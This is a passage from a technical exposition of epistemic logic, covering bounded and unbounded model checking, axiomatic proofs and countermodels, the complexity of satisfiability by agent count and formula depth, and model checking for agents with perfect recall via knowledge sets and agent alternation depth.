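3. It gives the result to the solver. If the solver finds suitable values, they spell out the two runs. If there are none, the program increases k by one and tries again.

With k = 1 there is no witness, because train 2 can at most start waiting. With k = 2 the solver finds one, in which train 2 approaches and enters the tunnel while train 1 stays away. Train 1 was also away in the initial state, when the tunnel was empty, so it can't tell the two situations apart. The two paths have three states each, so together they have 30 variables.

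Someone who stopped at k = 1 would have accepted a false claim. A failed search shows only that no witness exists within k steps, and there may be one that is a step longer. Lomuscio and Penczek note that one can rule out a witness only when k reaches the size of the model, though a smaller k is sometimes enough if one knows how far the furthest state is from the start. The trains have eight reachable states, all within three steps of the start, so the failed search at k = 3 proves the claim "when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not".

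Larger systems rarely allow this. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, VerICS, a tool that works this way, can efficiently handle state spaces of between 10^6 and 10^50 states, with k from about 10 to 40. If a 40-step search of a system with 10^50 states finds no counterexample, that is some reassurance, and may be the best anyone can get, but it doesn't verify the formula unless a separate argument shows that every state lies within 40 steps.

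Nesting makes the search larger. Each further knowledge operator adds a path, so refuting "always, a knows that b knows p" takes three runs: the actual one, one that a cannot tell from it, and one that b cannot tell from the second. The basic translation also copies the inner formula for every place where it might hold. For M_a M_b M_c p with k = 10, three paths of 11 states each give 33 places, so the three nested operators produce 33³ = 35,937 copies of p. A program that evaluates K_a K_b K_a … p directly without storing marks repeats work in the same way, and in both cases the remedy is to reuse the result for a repeated subformula. In a revised version of their survey *Symbolic model checking for temporal-epistemic logic*, Lomuscio and Penczek describe an encoding by van der Meyden and colleagues that gives a repeated subformula its own variable. They report that such encodings do better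 mainly on long and deeply nested formulas.

The method works only for formulas built from "on some path" and possibility operators, with negation only on basic facts. It can therefore refute a claim that agents always know a given fact, but not a claim that they never know it. Refuting "always, a does not know p" means showing that "on some path, eventually, a knows p", and no small fixed number of runs is enough to show that a knows something.

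Lomuscio and Penczek also describe unbounded model checking, which covers the whole language. For K_a φ, the program uses the solver to find a state where the formula fails, adds a condition that excludes that state and others like it, and repeats the search. When the solver finds no more failures, every counterexample has been excluded, and the accumulated conditions describe exactly the states where K_a φ holds.

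### Every model at once

We can show that a formula is valid by deriving it from axioms or by proving that it is enough to check finitely many models. Without a proof that finitely many are enough, checking one model after another cannot establish validity.

The basic axiom system in *Reasoning About Knowledge* consists of the laws of ordinary propositional logic and the axiom that agents know the consequences of what they know. It has two rules. One allows the step from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, and the other the step from φ to K_a φ, for a φ that one has already derived. For models where the links are equivalence relations, one adds as axioms the three properties of knowledge that such links guarantee, including that whatever an agent knows is true. A short derivation shows that K_a K_b p → K_a p is valid:

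1. K_b p → p, because what b knows is true.
2. K_a (K_b p → p), by the second rule.
3. K_a K_b p → K_a p, because a knows the consequences of what a knows.

The three-line proof thus covers infinitely many models, including infinite ones. Swapping the operators gives K_a K_b p → K_b K_a p, which looks equally plausible but fails in the card game. Let p be "b does not hold card 1" and let the deal be 123. Agent a holds card 1, so a knows that b has seen a different card, and K_a K_b p is true. But b, who holds card 2, thinks a may hold card 3. In that case a would not know whether b holds card 1, so K_b K_a p is false. Three of the six worlds, 123, 321 and 312, are enough for this countermodel.

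Every formula has either a derivation or a countermodel. Fagin and colleagues prove this by building a countermodel for any formula φ that the axioms cannot derive. Because φ has no derivation, ¬φ is consistent with the axioms. We can therefore extend it to a consistent set that contains, for each formula, either the formula or its negation. The worlds of the model are all the sets of this kind, including those that don't contain ¬φ. Agent a has a link from world V to world W if W contains every formula ψ for which V contains "a knows ψ". A formula is then true at a world exactly if the world contains it, so φ is false at any world that contains ¬φ.

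This model is infinite, but a version that uses only the subformulas of φ and their negations has at most 2^|φ| worlds, where |φ| is the length of φ. A program can therefore decide whether φ is valid without deriving it, by checking ¬φ in every model up to that size, though this is impractical. Written with "not" and "and" in place of the arrow, K_a K_b p → K_b K_a p has nine symbols, so the limit is 512 worlds. Two agents' links among 512 worlds can form 2^524,288 different patterns, and the program would have to check them all before declaring a formula of that length valid. Better procedures exist, but a search must still be complete to show that no countermodel exists, whereas anyone can check the three-world countermodel above by hand.

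### Should one check a model or prove a theorem?

In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) proposed representing an agent's knowledge by a suitable model and evaluating formulas in that model to find out what the agent knows. The standard approach in artificial intelligence, as Fagin et al. (1994) describe it in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases*, was to store the agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas and count a fact as known if one could prove it from the collection. A lecture handout by Nebel, Lindner and Engesser illustrates the choice between the two approaches with Alfred, a household robot that should remember that Mary knows the sun is shining, so that it doesn't tell her about the weather. If Alfred's knowledge is a model, an update adds or deletes worlds and links, and answering a question is model checking.

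Checking a formula in a single listed model takes less computation than checking whether it follows from a collection of formulas. The labelling algorithm is enough for the single model, but ψ follows from φ only if φ → ψ is valid, which means true in all models. Model checking also handles ignorance better. "Every player knows their own card" doesn't imply that b doesn't know a's card, so van Ditmarsch needed a separate condition for the players' ignorance. The six-world model doesn't need this condition, because b's link between 123 and 321 already means that b doesn't know a's card in either world.

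The field moved slowly in this direction. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, attempts to verify systems by theorem proving in epistemic logic attracted little attention, partly because of the complexity of the logics. The first work they know of on model checking multi-agent systems for knowledge and time was by van der Meyden and Shilov in 1999, eight years after the manifesto.

Before a formula can be checked, someone has to build the right model. Fagin and colleagues note in their textbook that their time bound assumes a program can quickly look up whether a basic fact is true at a world and which worlds an agent's links lead to. If the worlds are chess positions and the basic fact is "white can win from here", working out at which positions it is true may be very hard.

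Artemov (2022) has a more fundamental objection. A single model gives a truth value to every statement in the language, so it can represent only a complete description of a situation, and many descriptions, perhaps most, are incomplete. Suppose all we know about the card game is that each player has looked at their own card. Player a may also have peeked at b's. In the six-world model a doesn't know b's card, but in another model that fits the description equally well, a does. Checking either model gives a definite answer about whether a knows b's card, although the description leaves this open. Artemov proposes treating an epistemic situation as a set of formulas and asking what follows from them, which again means considering all models.

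How much this matters depends on where the description comes from. For a story about people, Artemov seems right, since the story rarely settles who knows what about whom. For a protocol, the program code settles most of it. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes how the model checker MCK takes the code of each agent's protocol, in which the designer declares some variables observable, and works out from these what the agent can know. The designer can also leave a gap in the code where an agent should act on what it knows, and MCK computes the test on the agent's own variables that fills it. But the result can be wrong if the declarations omit something an agent can see. If a real diner can see the third coin reflected in a wine glass, and nobody has declared that coin observable, the check will still report that the payer is anonymous.

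Model checking also gives less general results than a proof. Each check of the dining cryptographers protocol covers only one number of diners, so a successful check for eight doesn't show that the formula holds for nine. The argument that each possible payer determines how the hidden coins landed takes a few lines and covers any table of three or more.

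## What does depth cost when the claim is about every model?

Checking a given countermodel is quick, but finding one or proving that none exists takes much more computation. The amount depends on how large the smallest countermodel has to be, which depends on the number of agents and the depth of the formula.

### One agent

In S5, the standard logic of knowledge, the links are equivalence relations. The textbook chapter *Completeness and Complexity* shows that when there is only one agent, we can assume the agent considers every world in the model possible, so K_a ψ is either true at all worlds or false at all of them.

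This lets us shrink any model. If φ is true at a world w, we keep w and, for each part K_a ψ of the formula that is false, one world where ψ is false, and delete the rest. Agent a still knows everything it knew before, because it now considers fewer worlds possible, and each false K_a ψ is still false because we kept a world where ψ is false. If φ contains m modal operators, at most m + 1 worlds remain. Another textbook chapter, *Computability and Complexity*, gives this bound.

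The formula (M_a p ∧ M_a q) → M_a (p ∧ q) says that if a considers p possible and considers q possible, then a considers it possible that both are true. It has three modal operators, so if it has a countermodel, it has one with at most four worlds. Two worlds are enough, one where only p is true and one where only q is true.

A program can thus guess m + 1 worlds and check them, which puts satisfiability in NP, whatever the formula's depth. It is NP-complete because formulas of ordinary logic, which have no knowledge operators, are a special case. Validity is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Every invalid formula about one agent has a small countermodel, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, some valid ones have no comparably short proof in any proof system.

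The problem is easier still if we fix the set of basic facts. Two facts, for example, allow four different worlds, and there are 32 ways to choose a set of these worlds and an actual world within it. This number doesn't depend on the length of the formula, so a program can try every choice and decide satisfiability in linear time.

All this depends on what we assume about the agent. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that satisfiability for one agent is NP-complete in S5 but PSPACE-complete in several weaker logics. One of them is S4, which lacks S5's axiom that agents know what they don't know. Halpern and Rêgo trace the gap to this axiom in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, where they show that satisfiability is NP-complete for every one-agent modal logic that includes it. Philosophers who reject the axiom end up with a logic that is probably harder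 to compute with.

### Two agents

S5 loses its complexity advantage when there is a second agent. According to *Complexity of Modal Logics* (Spaan 1993), satisfiability for two S5 agents is PSPACE-complete. If the agents' links can form any pattern, a second agent doesn't raise the complexity, because the problem is already PSPACE-complete for one.

With two agents, a short formula can force a model to be very large. *Computability and Complexity* builds such a formula for models with arbitrary links, and we can adapt it to knowledge by letting a and b take turns. The formula of depth d uses facts that mark levels 0 to d and further facts p₁ to p_d. It imposes these conditions:

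1. The starting world is at level 0, and no world is at two levels.
2. At each world on level i, for i below d, one agent considers possible a world on level i + 1 where p_{i+1} is true, and another where it is false. This agent is a if i is even and b if i is odd.
3. The same agent knows, for each of p₁ to p_i, whether it is true.

To cover all the worlds on level i, the formula puts i alternating operators, K_a K_b K_a …, in front of the condition. Condition 2 makes the model branch, and condition 3 makes the new worlds inherit the values set earlier. Level i therefore has a world for each of the 2^i combinations of values of p₁ to p_i, and the model has at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1 worlds, arranged as a binary tree.

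The formula's length grows roughly as the square of the depth d, while the number of worlds doubles with each level. At depth 20 the model needs at least 2,097,151 worlds. The negation of the formula is not valid, but every countermodel to it is at least this large. The formula needs two agents. With only one, the conditions would contradict each other at level 1, because agent a would have to know whether p₁ is true while considering both answers possible.

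A program can still test such a formula without much memory, because it never has to store the whole tree. It starts with one world and picks which subformulas are true there. For each M_x ψ among them, it creates a world where ψ holds along with everything agent x knows, tests that world the same way, and then erases it. It stores only one branch at a time. The branch is no longer than the depth of the formula, and each world on it takes memory proportional to the formula's length. For the tree of depth 20, the program visits all two million worlds but never stores more than 21 of them. *Computability and Complexity* proves that this works in polynomial memory for one agent with arbitrary links, and reports similar algorithms for several S5 agents.

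We can use the same tree to show that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A quantified Boolean formula is a statement such as "for every value of p there is a value of q such that p and q differ", and deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. We can evaluate one with a tree that branches both ways at each "for every" and picks a single value at each "there is". To describe this tree, condition 2 can require two new worlds at each "for every" level and one at each "there is" level. A last condition requires the statement inside the quantifiers to be true on the bottom level. The resulting modal formula is satisfiable exactly if the quantified statement is true. In the example, the tree has five worlds: the root, one for each value of p, and one value of q under each. Each quantifier adds one to the modal depth.

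Validity for two or more agents is PSPACE-complete as well, because a program can decide it by testing the negation in the same way.

Vardi's *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning* (1989) studied agents who need not know everything that follows from what they know. The complexity was always in NP or in PSPACE, and the ability to combine distinct items of knowledge raised it to PSPACE. In the search described above, each new world has to satisfy everything the agent knows at once because agents can combine what they know.

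### Limiting the depth

Halpern showed in 1995 that if we limit the depth of the formulas, satisfiability becomes NP-complete for all the logics he considered, including those with several agents, except S4. If we also limit the number of basic facts, satisfiability can be decided in linear time for all of them, including S4.

The first result follows from the size of the tree. A world needs at most one successor for each possibility operator, so a model for a formula of length |φ| and depth k needs at most on the order of |φ|^k worlds. This is polynomial for a fixed k, though a formula of length 100 and depth 5 could need ten billion worlds. S4 is an exception because its links are transitive, so a single K_a reaches every level of the tree and the tree formula doesn't need deep nesting. *Computability and Complexity* states that the S4 problem is PSPACE-complete even at depth 2.

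Limiting only the depth of formulas leaves satisfiability NP-hard, because formulas of depth 0 already include all of propositional logic. Limiting only the number of basic facts leaves it PSPACE-complete for two S5 agents, even with a single fact.

"Linear time" here means time proportional to the length of the formula, multiplied by a constant that depends on the depth and the number of facts. Halpern noted that this constant "may be huge". Achilleos, Lampis and Mitsou, in *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability*, worked out how huge, for one agent whose links can form any pattern. (This logic is known as K. A world in it need not link even to itself.)

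The argument relies on counting types. The depth-n type of a world is the set of all formulas of depth at most n that are true there. Let f(n) be the number of possible depth-n types when there are v basic facts.

- At depth 0, a type only settles which facts are true, so f(0) = 2^v.
- At depth n + 1, it also settles which depth-n types occur among the worlds that the agent considers possible. There are 2^f(n) sets of depth-n types, so f(n+1) = 2^(f(n)+v).

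With one fact p there are two types at depth 0. At depth 1 there are eight, because p is either true or false, and in each case the agent may consider possible only worlds where p is true, only worlds where it is false, both kinds, or none. There are 2^9 = 512 types at depth 2 and 2^513, a number with 155 digits, at depth 3. For one S5 agent there would be only four types at depth 1 and at every greater depth.

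To test a formula of depth d, the program builds a single model containing a world of every type up to depth d − 1. It then adds a starting world and checks the formula for every possible combination of that world's links and facts. The numbers below are for formulas with one basic fact.

| Depth of the formula | Worlds in the model | Starting worlds to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 512 |
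| 3 | 522 | 2^513 |

For any fixed depth, the running time is linear in the length of the formula. But the constant factor is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth, and by depth 3 it is too large for any computer to finish.

### Why the tower stays

Achilleos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the tower of exponentials unless P = NP. They translate formulas of propositional logic, whose satisfiability is NP-complete, into modal formulas with one basic fact and very small depth. Because they have only one fact, they use patterns of links between worlds to tell thousands of variables apart.

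A world with no outgoing links stands for 0. A world stands for a larger number n if it links to at least one world for each position of a 1 in n's binary form, and to no other worlds. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s in positions 0 and 2, so a world for 5 links to a world for 0 and a world for 2. The world for 2 links to a world for 1, which links to a world for 0. The positions are much smaller than n, so the depth needed to describe n grows extremely slowly. Depth 5 is enough for every number up to 16, depth 6 for every number up to 65,536, and depth 7 for every number up to 2^65,536.

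The original formula is a list of clauses. Each clause says that at least one of its entries is true, and each entry says either that a particular variable is true or that it is false. In the modal version, the starting world links to one world per clause, and each clause's world links to one world per entry. Each entry's world links to a world standing for its variable's number, and also to one standing for 0 if the entry says the variable is false. The single basic fact is true at a world standing for i exactly when variable i is true. Further conditions require that all worlds standing for i agree on this fact and that each clause has a true entry.

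The modal formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and for 65,536 variables its depth is at most 9. Now suppose an algorithm decided the satisfiability of modal formulas of depth d in time f(d) times a polynomial in the formula's length, where f grows no faster than a tower of height d − 6. For the translated formulas, this tower would never exceed the number of variables. The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

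The tower in this theorem is needed only to keep the running time polynomial in the length of the formula. The branch-by-branch search does not meet that requirement, but it takes at most exponential time at any depth, so it is far faster than the table of types on a short, deep formula.

The proof uses worlds without links, which S5 does not allow, but a simple translation extends the result to two S5 agents, a and b. It adds a new fact r, true at all the original worlds. For each one-way link from w to v, it inserts a world where r is false, which a can't tell from w and b can't tell from v. It then replaces each K_a ψ in the formula with K_a (¬r → K_b (r → ψ)), working from the inside out. Following a's link and then b's now replaces following the original link. The translation doubles the formula's depth, so the tower is about half as high for a given depth.

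### Other ways to measure a formula

Depth is a poor guide to how hard the check is if formulas of depth 9 can encode ordinary satisfiability problems with tens of thousands of variables. Achilleos and colleagues propose other measures, again for one agent with arbitrary links. The first two, diamond dimension and box dimension, require a formula in which negation applies only to basic facts. They are named after ◇, the usual symbol for a possibility operator, and □, the symbol for an operator like K_a.

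| Part of the formula | Diamond dimension | Box dimension |
|---|---|---|
| a basic fact or its negation | 0 | 0 |
| φ ∧ ψ | sum of the two | larger of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | larger of the two | sum of the two |
| K_a φ | same as for φ | 1 more than for φ |
| M_a φ | 1 more than for φ | same as for φ |

A satisfiable formula of diamond dimension k has a model whose size is at most exponential in k. Each M_a may need its own world, and "and" requires the worlds for both sides, while "or" requires them for only one. K_a adds no worlds, because it only restricts existing ones. Achilleos and colleagues give the growth in model size as 2^(k/2), but a formula that asks for three different successors at every level needs about 3^(k/3) worlds, which is slightly more. Deciding satisfiability then takes time proportional to the length of the formula, with a factor that is doubly exponential in k.

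Even this is far less than a tower, and it is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is a widely believed assumption that no algorithm for ordinary satisfiability with n variables has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

Box dimension does the same for validity. *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability* (Achilleos, Lampis and Mitsou, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, defines it and proves that a formula's box dimension equals the diamond dimension of its negation. A formula can have a low box dimension and a high diamond dimension, or the reverse.

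Suppose someone may have drawn one of n cards, where n is at least 2. Let c_i say that it was card i, and let e abbreviate "exactly one card was drawn". Consider the claim that if a knows e, then a can rule out at least one card:

K_a e → (K_a ¬c₁ ∨ K_a ¬c₂ ∨ … ∨ K_a ¬c_n)

The depth is 1 for any n. The diamond dimension is also 1, because removing the arrow turns the first part into M_a ¬e. A single-world model satisfies the claim, since an agent who considers only card 1 possible can rule out all the others. But the box dimension is n, and every countermodel needs at least n worlds, because a has to consider each card possible. So the possibility operators joined by "and" limit the work of finding a model for a formula, and the knowledge operators joined by "or" limit the work of refuting it or proving it valid.

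Modal width applies to both problems, because negating a formula doesn't change its width. The width is the largest number of different subformulas that stand directly inside an operator at any one level of nesting. A nest of 20 knowledge operators in front of one fact has width 1, because only one such subformula occurs at each level.

The algorithm works upwards from the deepest level. For each level it makes a table of all combinations of truth values for the basic facts and for that level's subformulas, and marks the combinations that can occur at some world. To decide whether a combination can occur, it looks for suitable successors in the table one level down. With v facts, depth d and width w, the running time is at most proportional to 2^(2v+3w) · d · w times the length of the formula. The depth is not in the exponent. For the nest of 20 operators, the factor in front of the length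 is only 640, whereas the size of the table of types would be a tower of exponentials.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, probably no algorithm depends much less steeply on the width. Width is also not always a better measure than depth, since the translated formulas in the tower proof have small depth but a width that grows at least as fast as the number of variables. Achilleos and colleagues leave for later work how the new measures behave with several agents or with more restricted links.

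*Does Treewidth Help in Modal Satisfiability?* (Praveen, 2010) shows that, for one agent, the effect of limiting depth depends on which patterns of links between worlds are allowed. Praveen draws a graph of which facts and subformulas occur in which clauses, and measures its treewidth, which is low when the graph is close to being a tree. If the links can form any pattern, limiting both depth and treewidth makes satisfiability tractable, meaning that the time is polynomial in the formula's length with an exponent that doesn't depend on the limits. If the links only have to be transitive, the same two limits are probably not enough. If the links form an equivalence relation, limiting treewidth is enough at any depth.

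## What does nested knowledge cost when agents remember everything they have observed?

When a model lists all its worlds, each nested knowledge operator takes one more pass over the links. This assumes that an agent's links depend only on the current state. An agent that remembers earlier observations can tell apart two situations that look the same now but came about differently, so its links have to connect histories, which are the sequences of states the system has gone through so far. Checking then takes far more computation, and the amount depends on how often nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another.

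### What an agent can remember

Researchers work with several assumptions about memory, which differ in when an agent confuses two histories.

- An agent with no memory confuses two histories if its observation at the end of both is the same.
- An agent with a clock also knows how many steps have passed, so the two histories must have the same length as well.
- An agent with bounded recall has a fixed amount of memory, for example its last n observations.
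- An agent with synchronous perfect recall remembers every observation and counts every step. It confuses two histories only if they have the same length and look the same to it at every step.
- An agent with asynchronous perfect recall remembers its observations in order but doesn't notice a step that leaves its observation unchanged. "White, white, grey" and "white, grey" are the same to it.

*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) uses three small systems to show what an observer can find out. Each system may develop a fault at some point. The observer, a, sees the signals p and r but not the fault. If no fault occurs, a sees p forever.

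- In the silent system, p also shows at every step of a faulty run.
- In the flicker system, p goes missing at the step where the fault occurs and then comes back for good.
- In the delayed system, p continues through the fault and for any number of steps after it, and then r replaces it forever.

With synchronous perfect recall, agent a never learns of the fault in the silent system. In the flicker system, a learns of it at once and remembers it. In the delayed system, a learns of it as soon as r appears. This always happens eventually, but there is no bound on how many steps it takes.

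With less memory, agent a loses track of the fault in the flicker system. Suppose the system starts in working order, so that a fault can occur from step 2 on. An observer without memory knows about the fault at the step where p is missing, but one step later it sees p again and can no longer tell that a fault occurred. Adding a clock doesn't help at that later step, because a fault-free run also shows p then. A clock does help at step 2, where an observer who sees p can work out that nothing has gone wrong yet. An observer that keeps its last three observations knows about the fault for three steps.

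What an observer knows can also depend on whether it counts steps. In a variant from Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), r always appears exactly two steps after the fault. An observer with synchronous perfect recall can tell at any later time how long ago the fault occurred. With asynchronous perfect recall it can't, because it doesn't notice how long r has been showing.

On the flicker system, one bit of memory would work as well as perfect recall, as long as the designer knew to set it when p became false. Perfect recall is the safer assumption when nobody can predict which observations will matter, or when the observer is an eavesdropper who may have recorded everything.

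### From a finite system to an infinite model

With perfect recall, K_a φ is true or false at a history, and even a system with three states has infinitely many histories. The silent system has n histories of length n, one without a fault and one for each step from 2 to n at which the fault could have occurred. They all look the same to a, so a has links between all of them. The histories of length n + 1 form another such group, with one more member. The flicker system also has n histories of length n, but a can tell them all apart. Both Kripke models are infinite, so the labelling algorithm would never finish.

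However, many histories agree on everything that matters for a given question. To find out whether a knows some fact about the present, a program needs only the final state of each history that a considers possible. These states make up a's knowledge set, the states the system could be in given everything a has observed. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024), in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, give the usual rule for updating it. The new set contains every state that the system can reach in one step from a state in the old set and that matches the new observation.

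The delayed system needs four states: ok, fault (the step at which the fault occurs), hidden (the fault has occurred but p is still showing) and revealed (r is showing). From ok the system goes to ok or fault. From fault or hidden it goes to hidden or revealed, but it can't stay in hidden forever. It then stays in revealed. The table shows a run in which the fault occurs at step 2 and r appears at step 5.

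| Step | Actual state | Signal | Reachable from the old set | a's knowledge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ok | p | | ok |
| 2 | fault | p | ok, fault | ok, fault |
| 3 | hidden | p | all four | ok, fault, hidden |
| 4 | hidden | p | all four | ok, fault, hidden |
| 5 | revealed | r | all four | revealed |
| 6 | revealed | r | revealed | revealed |

Agent a knows that a fault has occurred once ok is no longer in the set, which happens at step 5. In the silent system, ok never leaves the set. The flicker system replaces the states hidden and revealed with a state "after". Its set contains only ok until the fault, then only fault, and then only after. The signal is p both before and after the fault, and a only has to remember whether the set contains ok or after.

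The program can now build a finite model in which each world is a state paired with a knowledge set. Agent a cannot tell two worlds apart if they have the same set and both states belong to it. Only seven worlds can occur in the delayed system. The labelling algorithm runs on this model as on any other listed model, and shows, for example, that a knows of the fault in only one world, the state revealed paired with the set {revealed}. For a system with N states and m agents, the new model has up to N · 2^(mN) worlds, since each agent has its own set.

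Nesting knowledge operators for the same agent needs nothing further. Histories that agent a can't tell apart give a the same knowledge set, so a knows the same things in all of them. The program can therefore evaluate K_a ¬K_a p in this model just as it evaluates K_a p.

### A second agent in the nest

The agent alternation depth of a formula is the largest number of switches between agents along a nest of knowledge operators, counting the first operator as one. K_a p and K_a ¬K_a p have depth 1, K_b K_a p has depth 2, and K_a K_b K_a p has depth 3. Side-by-side operators don't add up, so K_a p ∧ K_b p has depth 1.

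At agent alternation depth 2, one knowledge set per agent is no longer enough. Suppose a system can develop three types of fault, x, y and z, and two agents, a and b, are watching it. Agent a sees the signal p, and agent b sees a lamp that lights for one step when a fault occurs.

| Type of fault | a's signal at that step | b's lamp at that step |
|---|---|---|
| x | missing | red |
| y | missing | amber |
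| z | p as usual | amber |

Faults of types x, y and z all lead to the same state, *after*, in which a sees p and b's lamp is off. One step after a fault of type x or y, a's and b's knowledge sets both contain only *after*. If the fault was of type x, b knows that a knows about it, because b saw the red lamp. If it was of type y, b saw amber and can't rule out z. After a fault of type z, a would have noticed nothing, and a's knowledge set would be *ok*, *z* and *after*. So K_b K_a "a fault has occurred" is true after a fault of type x and false after one of type y, although the actual state and both knowledge sets are identical.

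The remedy is to give b a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible state and the knowledge set that a would have there. After x, b's set has one pair, in which a's knowledge set contains only the state after. After y, it has two. With another switch, as in K_a K_b K_a, a needs a set whose elements include b's sets of pairs, and so on. The system in this example has five states, so there are 32 sets of states, 160 pairs, and 2^160 sets of pairs, a number with 49 digits. Most of these never occur in a given system, but in the worst case the number of sets the program must handle is a tower of exponentials that gains a level with every switch.

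### How much memory the check needs

Van der Meyden and Shilov proved the main early results, for linear time and synchronous perfect recall, in a 1999 paper. Without common knowledge, model checking is decidable but nonelementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas. With common knowledge, it is undecidable if the language also has "until" and PSPACE-complete if it does not.

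Dropping "until" makes the check much easier because a formula whose only temporal operator is "next" looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Since the agents count steps, they confuse only histories of equal length, so the check involves only short histories. There may be exponentially many, but a program can follow links from one to the next while storing only a few at a time. With "until", a formula can express that something eventually happens, and the histories can then be arbitrarily long.

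Common knowledge among agents who remember everything is enough to simulate any computer. A history of length n can encode the contents of a memory with n cells. Suppose a system writes out two memory contents side by side, cell by cell, where the two are either identical or one computation step apart, and agent a sees one copy while agent b sees the other. A chain of histories in which a and b alternately can't tell one from the next then follows the computation step by step. Common knowledge covers chains of any length, and "eventually" covers memories of any size, so a program that could check formulas combining them could also decide whether an arbitrary computation ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

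Shilov, Garanina and Choe developed a direct model-checking algorithm for the branching-time logic CTL with knowledge and synchronous perfect recall, and gave a detailed bound on its running time. Earlier work had proved the problem decidable by translating it into a much more general logic, and had shown that its complexity is nonelementary.

The exact complexity for a given number of switches was an open question for 20 years. Bozzelli and colleagues settled it by proving that model checking is (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete for formulas of agent alternation depth at most k. This class allows polynomial memory at k = 1, exponential memory at k = 2, doubly exponential memory at k = 3, and one more exponential for each further increase in k. The result holds for synchronous and asynchronous perfect recall, and for linear time (LTLK), branching time (CTLK) and their common extension CTL*K. For linear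 time, the best earlier upper bound was one exponential higher.

The upper bound at k = 1 depends on checking the formula without writing down the big model. The program follows one path and stores only the current state and each agent's current knowledge set, which takes one bit per state for each agent. At each step it guesses the next state, updates the sets and checks the formula's temporal claims. The search can stop after a bounded number of steps because Bozzelli and colleagues prove that if some path satisfies a path formula ψ, then so does one made of an initial segment followed by a repeating loop, each shorter than N · 2^(mN + |ψ|) steps. For ten states, two agents and a formula of size 5, the limit for each part is about 336 million steps, which a 29-bit counter can track.

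For larger k, the program removes one switch at a time. It builds the full model of states and knowledge sets, finds the worlds where the innermost subformulas of agent alternation depth 1 hold, and records each result as a new basic fact. This leaves a formula with one fewer switch and an exponentially larger model. After k − 1 rounds, the formula has agent alternation depth 1, and the program checks it along a path as before.

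The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth. The proof uses the problem of filling a grid of a given width and any height with square tiles from a finite set of types, so that touching edges have the same colour. If the width is a tower of k exponentials with n at the top, this problem is k-EXPSPACE-complete. Bozzelli and colleagues construct a system of polynomial size that writes out candidate grids tile by tile, and a formula of agent alternation depth k + 1 that holds exactly if one of the grids is a correct tiling.

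Each tile has to match the one above it, which the system writes a whole row later. A small system can't count that far, so it writes an address with every tile. In a row of 16 cells, an address has four bits, and the system labels each bit with its position, a two-bit number. For example, cell 14 is 0111 with the lowest bit first, so the system writes 0 at position 0 and 1 at positions 1, 2 and 3. In longer rows, the positions are also long numbers whose bits need labels, and each exponential adds a layer of labels.

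The system can also write wrong addresses, which the knowledge operators have to rule out. As it writes, it may mark two addresses and one bit inside each. Agent 1 sees which addresses are marked but not which bits, so "Agent 1 knows that the marked bits are equal" covers every possible choice of bits, and one knowledge operator is enough to compare two whole addresses. But the claim should cover only choices in which the two bits have the same position, and checking this means comparing the two position numbers one layer down. Agent 2 sees the marks on the bits but not those on the addresses, so an operator K_2 inside K_1 can make that comparison. Each further layer needs another switch between agents.

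The proof needs only two agents and, for each k, a single fixed formula, so the difficulty comes from the size of the system. When agents have no memory, checking a fixed CTLK formula takes time proportional to the size of the model. With perfect recall, there is a fixed formula of agent alternation depth 2 that takes exponential memory to check. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because EXPSPACE is known to be larger than PSPACE. These are worst-case results, and some special kinds of formula have better bounds.

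### Comparing the memory assumptions

The table gives the complexity of model checking for a listed system, where k is the agent alternation depth. Most of the entries follow the summary by Bozzelli and colleagues. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes between P and PSPACE. NP is at its first level, and each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

| What agents remember | CTLK | LTLK and CTL*K |
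|---|---|---|
| Current observation | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Current observation and a clock | In PSPACE, hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, without common knowledge | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Everything, with common knowledge | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Everything, with step counting, but agents never learn | In PSPACE, hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE-complete |

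The results in the rows for the current observation, for the clock and for agents that never learn hold with or without common knowledge. The table omits bounded recall because it reduces to the first row if each agent's memory is put into the states of the system. This enlarges the model by a polynomial factor if the number of agents is fixed and their memories are given as finite machines. If agents remember a window of their last n states, the growth is exponential in n.

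When k = 1, perfect recall does not change the complexity class of model checking for linear-time logic, because the problem is already PSPACE-complete for agents without memory. For branching-time logic, perfect recall raises the complexity from P to PSPACE. The model checker MCMAS supports only agents without memory, while MCK also supports clocks and both kinds of perfect recall.

A clock makes branching time harder because a step count can encode a lot of information. Suppose a system has separate cycles of lengths 3 and 5 and may start in either. After m steps, the position in each cycle is the remainder when m is divided by its length. If even positions stand for "true" and odd ones for "false", the two cycles run through all four combinations of truth values within 15 steps. A blind agent with a clock considers exactly one position in each cycle possible, so a claim about what it knows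 is a claim about the whole combination. With longer cycles, temporal operators can express "for every combination there is a combination such that …". Each alternation multiplies the cycle lengths, so the system stays small only for a fixed number of alternations. This is why the proof gives hardness for each level of the polynomial hierarchy but not for PSPACE. A 2019 conference version of the paper by Bozzelli and colleagues relied on an earlier announcement to state that the problem was PSPACE-complete, and they corrected this in 2024.

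### Agents that never learn

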